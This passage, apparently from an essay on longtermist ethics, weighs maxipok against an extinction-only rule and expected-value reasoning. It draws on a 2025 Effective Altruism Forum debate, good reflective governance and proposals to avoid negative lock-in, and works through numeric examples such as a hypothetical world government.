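People can tell the two kinds of case apart by asking whether a measure would itself permanently change how survivors live. The asteroid defense wouldn't, so they can go by the risk of catastrophe alone. The charter would, so they should estimate the loss and compare it with *d* / (1 − *r* + *d*), where *r* is the risk without the measure and *d* is how much the measure reduces it. With this amendment, maxipok would be a good rule of thumb for a large class of decisions, but people would have to go back to expected value in exactly the cases that critics raise.

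### How easily people can agree on what extinction is

Another apparent advantage of the extinction-only rule is that anyone can recognize extinction, whereas people with different values disagree about which surviving futures have lost most of their potential. A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum from March 17 to 23, 2025, gives some evidence of how large this advantage is.

The organizers introduced the question in a post titled *Announcing*. Forum users placed themselves on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement with the statement that an extra person or dollar would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which we survive. Footnotes defined "our" as all Earth-originating intelligent life and limited improving those futures to means other than reducing extinction risk.

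This wording separated extinction from survival in a bad future. The organizers put irreversibly bad futures, such as rule by an immortal dictator or permanent pre-industrial scarcity, on the "value of the future" side. Someone who wanted above all to prevent a permanent tyranny therefore had to vote against prioritizing extinction prevention, even though maxipok includes preventing such a tyranny under the wider definition. The debate compared the extinction-only rule with everything else, and a follower of maxipok could vote on either side.

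Voters also disagreed about what the statement meant. Tremlett (2025) collected their explanations in *Discussion Thread*. William Kiely agreed fairly strongly with the statement, but he deliberately ignored its first footnote, because under it an AI system could kill every human without causing "extinction" as long as the AI survived. Cotton-Barratt accepted the footnote and disagreed with the statement, since he thought that most of the danger from AI then didn't count as extinction risk.

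Toby Tremlett, who ran the discussion, considered a revision that would count a world of morally valuable digital minds as survival and a world of AI systems without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt replied that people who don't believe in objective moral truths might then keep disagreeing about what extinction was. He suggested dividing the debate using four aims that MacAskill had distinguished. One side would include having any future at all and making human control more likely, and the other would include making human-controlled futures better and making AI-controlled futures better.

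People's estimates of extinction risk depended heavily on how they defined extinction. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a discussion between invited guests and forum users held during the debate, a user posting as finm put the chance of extinction this century well below 1 percent, reasoning that surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that such systems would count as life or matter morally, and put the chance at about 90 percent without a moratorium. They also disagreed about how dangerous AI is, but much of the gap came from whether they counted AI successors as survivors.

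The organizers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote in an image and gives no figure in its text. A precise average would mean little anyway, because voters were answering different questions.

Extinction is easy to identify when an asteroid sterilizes the planet, but hard to identify when humans have successors. This narrows the extinction-only rule's advantage over maxipok without removing it, because followers of maxipok face the same question about successors and also have to judge every future in which humans survive.

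Some forum users thought the choice between the two aims rarely arises. jackva objected that few interventions predictably serve one aim more than the other, and that debating the choice in public could alienate potential allies. A commenter on the announcement compared an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it may kill you and because it may leave you badly injured. If most available projects reduce both dangers, following the extinction-only rule, maxipok or expected value will usually lead to the same work, so any of them will look reliable until a case like the police force comes up.

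### Whether rivals can agree on avoiding catastrophe

A commenter on Forethought's summary argues that maxipok is easier to coordinate around because states that want different futures may still cooperate to prevent the worst ones. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter fears that abandoning maxipok would push people toward "pivotal acts", drastic steps by one party that settle the course of events for everyone.

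Tremlett gave a similar reason for favoring work on preventing extinction. He wrote in the discussion thread that most moral views recommend preventing it, and that he knew of no other way to shape the future with such wide support. He also suspected that visions of the future he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would look bad to him today. But several voters in the same thread expected the future to contain more suffering than happiness and saw little or no value in prolonging it.

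The argument supports the extinction-only rule better than it supports maxipok, because two rivals may each regard the other's permanent victory as an existential catastrophe. Suppose one state assigns a value of 0.4 to a world its rival leads forever and 0.9 to a world it leads itself. Backing down in a crisis would avoid war but guarantee the rival's victory. Confrontation carries a 60 percent risk of extinction, a 30 percent chance that the rival wins, and a 10 percent chance that the state wins.

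If the threshold for an OK outcome is 0.5, backing down has no chance of reaching it and confrontation has a 10 percent chance, so a side following maxipok would choose confrontation. But backing down has the higher expected value, 0.40 compared with 0.21. If the rival reasons the same way, neither side will back down. If both followed the extinction-only rule, they would avoid the war.

States can also coordinate successfully and still accept a bad trade-off. In the Strong World Government example, governments with different aims unite against extinction and accept a permanent loss of freedom in exchange.

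In the symposium, MacAskill agreed that extinction prevention attracts a broader coalition, but inferred that altruists deciding where to put extra effort should look more closely at everything else. He noted that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, cutting everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 a person, or more than $3 trillion nationwide. MacAskill doesn't expect the government to spend that much, but he expects public demand to grow as the dangers become clearer. He sees almost no latent demand for, say, putting resources outside the solar system to their best use.

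Other participants doubted the figure. Tremlett pointed out that officials designed it for much smaller trade-offs, and another user noted that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. But MacAskill's main point is that a cause everyone already supports may have less need of one more supporter, and that doesn't depend on the exact sum.

Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, described trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, a view he called cynical and oversimplified. Rivals who see them that way will resist. John added that few people compete for control of the distant future, so changes that shift power only much later may face less opposition. The trust that maxipok can inspire matters most to states drafting a treaty, while the neglect that MacAskill describes matters most to a donor choosing a cause.

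### Good reflective governance

Cotton-Barratt has proposed a second target to go with maxipok. He thinks a future close to the best one depends on many decisions, and that people are very unlikely to get them all right by luck. If there were only twenty such decisions, each with a 50 percent chance of going well, the chance that all twenty would go well is about one in a million. He concludes that great futures will mostly come from some process that makes good decisions systematically, which he calls good reflective governance.

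He then asks how anyone today could bring it about. People can make specific plans for perhaps twenty years ahead and can foresee very little beyond a thousand, except states that perpetuate themselves. Extinction is one such state. Good reflective governance may be another, because a society that decides well would take care to leave its successors at least as able to decide well.

People should therefore try to make humanity more likely to reach such a state before foresight runs out, and less likely to fall into catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt doesn't want anyone to rush, since a flawed version of that state could also perpetuate itself. For example, a thoughtful dictatorship might reflect for a million years and still miss what is valuable. For now he favors truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity across society, and more research into what good reflection requires.

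This rule is more definite than "maximize expected value" because it identifies one event that people should try to make more likely. It also gives governments a reason to hesitate over the Strong World Government, which would reduce moral diversity. Suppose humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving without the world government and is certain to survive with it, but survivors have a 50 percent chance of reaching good reflective governance without it and a 48 percent chance with it. The overall chance is 49.5 percent (0.99 × 0.50) without the world government and 48 percent with it, so governments should vote no.

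As a decision rule, this is maxipok with a more demanding definition of success. People who pursued it alone would treat every other surviving future as a failure, including some that might be fairly good. They would also ignore a permanent flaw that left reflection intact, such as one bad clause that no later generation could repeal. As Cotton-Barratt admits, nobody yet knows all the ingredients of good reflective governance, so people can't reliably tell which policies lead there. His proposal is useful as a research program and as a reason to keep inquiry free, but people can't yet use it to decide a close vote.

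### Grand challenges and better lock-ins

MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", a category that includes existential risks but is much broader. A grand challenge is an event whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent. Their candidates include the rights of digital beings and the governance of space.

The 0.1 percent minimum makes this test look exact, and rough estimates can sometimes show that an issue meets it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the first laws on digital minds become permanent, that bad laws would then reduce the future's value by 5 percent, and that lawmakers' decisions could change the chance of bad laws by 40 percentage points. Multiplying the three gives 0.2 percent, twice the minimum.

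But people need an estimate of expected value to apply the test. The vote on the Strong World Government passes easily, since the two options differ by about 4 percent. Governments should therefore take the vote seriously, but passing the test doesn't show which way they should vote. The category can help people decide what to study, where a factor-of-two error does little harm, but they still need to compare expected values to make the choice itself.

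The paper's other replacement for "minimize existential risk" is "avoid negative lock-in events, and improve any lock-ins that do occur". MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for example by temporarily banning claims on resources in space. They also suggest spreading power among the institutions that will govern AGI, and having major treaties lapse unless governments renew them.

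As a rule for choosing between fixed options, avoiding negative lock-in is no more definite than maximizing expected value. A world government that reduces the future's value by 5 percent is a negative lock-in whether the risk of extinction is 1 percent or 60 percent, but governments should accept it if the risk is 60 percent. Extinction is also permanent, so people choosing between the two would have to compare how bad and how likely each is, which is the calculation the heuristic was meant to spare them.

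The advice is more useful to people who can still design new options. Suppose the Strong World Government's charter lapsed after fifty years unless governments renewed it, and other defenses against bioweapons would be ready by then. If there were a 90 percent chance that people would remove the charter's flaws at that point, expected value would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.995 (ignoring the first fifty years, which are a negligible part of the whole). That is higher than the expected value of the permanent charter (0.95) or of no world government (0.99). With the renewal clause, the world government is worth forming as long as the chance of reform is above 80 percent. Under maxipok, governments would have no reason to add the clause, because the chance of an OK outcome is 100 percent with or without it.
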